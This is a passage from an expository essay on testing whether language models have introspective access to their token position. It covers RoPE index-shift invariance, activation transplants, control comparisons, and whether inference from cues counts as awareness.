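If the model's answers differ between texts with the same number of tokens, it is using cues. If they agree, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that knew its tokenizer well could correct for the difference between the texts. Experimenters could therefore vary other cues, for example by comparing one long document with ninety short turns, or ordinary prose with random tokens. They would need to match the lengths of the texts using the tokenizer of the model they were testing.

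### Why shifting every index should change nothing

The third test seems the most direct. An experimenter leaves the text alone and tells the network that its tokens occupy positions 50,000 to 150,000 instead of 0 to 100,000. In a standard RoPE model, however, this should have no effect at all. Suppose a query q is at position m, a key k is at position n, and the experimenter raises both indices by Δ. By the RoPE identity, the score becomes

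(R(m+Δ)q)ᵀ(R(n+Δ)k) = qᵀR((n+Δ) − (m+Δ))k = qᵀR(n−m)k,

which is the original score. The same holds for the whole network:

1. The vectors that enter the first layer depend on the tokens and not on their indices, so the shift leaves the first layer's queries, keys and values unchanged.
2. The scores are unchanged by the identity above. The causal mask depends on the order of the tokens, which is also the same, so softmax produces the same weights.
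3. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so each head outputs the same weighted average and the layer's feed-forward part receives the same input.
4. The second layer therefore starts from the same vectors as before, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

The shift doesn't change the next-token probabilities, so the model's output stays the same apart from randomness in sampling. This holds even for a model with perfect access to its position, because it would get that position from the causal mask or from the distance to the start token, and the shift changes neither. An unchanged answer therefore can't distinguish access to position from inference from cues.

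Rounding can produce a change where the theory predicts none. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied uniform shifts of up to 2,000 positions to LLaMA-2-7B, using 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. The attention weights stayed the same with 32-bit numbers but changed in the 16-bit format bfloat16, mostly in the attention paid to the first token. In a related measurement, the discrepancy grew with the length of the text. They measured attention and didn't ask the model anything. If a model's stated position changed after a uniform shift in bfloat16, an experimenter would have to repeat the test with 32-bit numbers before drawing a conclusion.

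A partial shift would be more useful. If the start token stays at index 0 and all the others move up by 50,000, each of them moves 50,000 positions further from the start token, but the number of tokens and the distances between the shifted tokens stay the same. A model that relies on its distance from the start token might give a higher answer, while one that relies on how many tokens the causal mask lets it attend to might not. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) gives a reason to expect little change, because it reports activations that vary steadily with position and depend on a token's place in the causal mask, not on its position index. A partial shift could also disrupt the many heads that attend to the start token, so a garbled answer wouldn't be evidence of access.

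Models with learned position vectors are different because a uniform shift changes the vectors added to their inputs. In those models, the test could show whether the stated position depends on those vectors. But these models have short context windows, and few current models are built this way.

### Transplanting a position

The fourth test changes the represented position directly while leaving the text alone. An experimenter would first run the model on many varied texts and compute m(t), the average activation at position t in a chosen layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text. The experimenter would then ask for the position at the end of a 100,000-token prompt and replace the activation a with

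a − m(100,000) + m(20,000).

If the model answers from this representation, its answer should fall towards 20,000. Inserting the averages for 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 should produce answers in the same order. The order matters because a model might only detect that something is odd and then give a familiar number, much as Lederman and Mahowald's models produced "apple". The experimenter should also ask for the length of one file in the prompt, and that answer should not change.

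Tang and colleagues interpret such experiments by comparing two scores, one on natural activations and one on altered ones. Applied to position, the possible results would be:

| Accurate on ordinary prompts | Follows the transplanted position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answer bypasses the representation, for example by using cues |
| No | Yes | The model responds to the intervention but doesn't read its position in normal use |
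| Yes | Yes | Evidence of positional access |

Even the last result could occur if a model estimates its position from visible cues, stores the estimate in its activations and reports it from there. The transplant would then move that estimate. Experimenters could check this by computing m(t) separately for books with few bytes per token and for books with many. If the two averages at 100,000 tokens differ in the way that averages from different positions normally do, the model is probably storing apparent length rather than a token count.

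A negative result would be weak evidence. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes a test that replaces a small transformer's latest activation with one from another sequence. If the network's behavior doesn't change, it must be recomputing what it needs from earlier tokens. A model with 100,000 earlier tokens in its context could do the same, so replacing the activation at the last token alone may have no effect. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the change, as Tang and colleagues point out, and the representation may be spread over many components. Ruscio and colleagues found no single place where position could be removed in the models they studied.

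The choice of layer for a transplant also matters. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) tested a network with both position vectors and RoPE. After the second layer, removing the position vectors did no more damage than removing random vectors of the same size. In a network with only position vectors, removing them did more damage throughout. A transplant in the middle of a RoPE model might therefore edit a direction that the network no longer uses for position.

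Several experiments have altered positional activations and measured the effect on attention:

- *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes swapping the positional component between the first two positions, one of several interventions that weakened the usual concentration of attention on the first token.
- *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that removing the positional part of queries and keys disrupted the usual decline in attention to distant tokens.
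- *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* reports an experiment on Mistral-7B with a list of 50 key-value pairs. Subtracting 0.3 from one number in the activations of the 26th or 36th pair greatly increased the attention to that pair, even above the level of the first.

These results show that positional activations affect how a model distributes its attention, but not whether they affect what it says about its position. Other experiments have replaced different internal representations and observed changes in what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a count of characters and changed where Claude put a line break, and G. and Lindsey replaced a cached intention and changed whether Llama reported that someone had written the start of its answer. A full test of positional access would transplant a position and ask the model about it.

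### A second reader

Song and colleagues' comparison of a model with an outside observer was informative because the observer didn't share the model's temperature. The same comparison is less informative for position, because a second model that reads the same 100,000 tokens is itself at about position 100,000 and could report its own position in place of the first model's. If the two models do equally well, both may be using cues or both may have access to their position.

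Xu and colleagues came close to this test when they asked four models how large the same transcripts were. But they were comparing the models' accuracy, and no model had a more privileged relation to the transcripts than the others.

The comparison would be more informative if the second model had the cues but not the position. An experimenter could cut the transcript into 5,000-token pieces, show the second model each piece in a fresh context, and add up its length estimates. The second model would never be much more than 5,000 tokens into its context. But estimating the lengths of twenty short texts may be easier than estimating the length of one long one, so the second model could be more accurate even if the first had some access to its position.

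A simple statistical model would be a better control. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. They found that small classifiers given only the raw input did at least as well as the language models, so the task hadn't required privileged access. For position, an experimenter could try to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, from the number of characters, lines and turns. If those predictions closely matched the answers, positional access would add little to the explanation. If the model's errors instead followed those of a position probe on texts that looked the same, a transplant would be worth doing.

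### Whether reliable inference counts as awareness

Developers already use the word "awareness" for models that read or infer their position. Anthropic calls its running token count "context awareness", and the "context length awareness" defined by Shao and colleagues includes estimates from any source. There is a reasonable case for this usage, since a train passenger who watches the stations go by is aware of how far the journey has got, even without an inner sense of distance. Comșa and Shanahan take no stand on how human introspection works, but their definition of introspection matches philosophical accounts in which people infer their own mental states by the same methods they use to infer other people's. They also cite a proposal by Kammerer and Frankish that introspection means representing one's current mental states in a form that can guide behaviour. An agent that saves its work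 because it infers that its window is nearly full is at least using its estimate to guide behaviour.

One argument against counting inference from cues as introspection is that it lacks introspection's practical value. Song and colleagues value introspection because a model's reports could replace an outside evaluator, but a tokenizer does better than a model that guesses its position from the transcript. Singh and colleagues accept that some theories of introspection allow inference, but argue that these are easier to satisfy and aren't what people mean when they claim that models have "introspective awareness". Inference can also fail without warning when the cues change. The models that reported a high temperature after every crazy sentence would have looked competent if the experimenters had never asked for a crazy sentence at a low temperature.

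Specifying what the model is aware of resolves much of this disagreement. A model that reliably infers its position, including in dense code, sparse prose and conversations with unfamiliar numbers of turns, is aware of a fact about its context, but this doesn't make it aware of anything inside itself. A successful transplant wouldn't settle whether it has that internal awareness either. A network could convert a positional vector straight into the words "about 20,000 tokens", as it does with other vectors and words. That would be positional access and would meet Lindsey's requirement of grounding, but the network could still lack the second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require.
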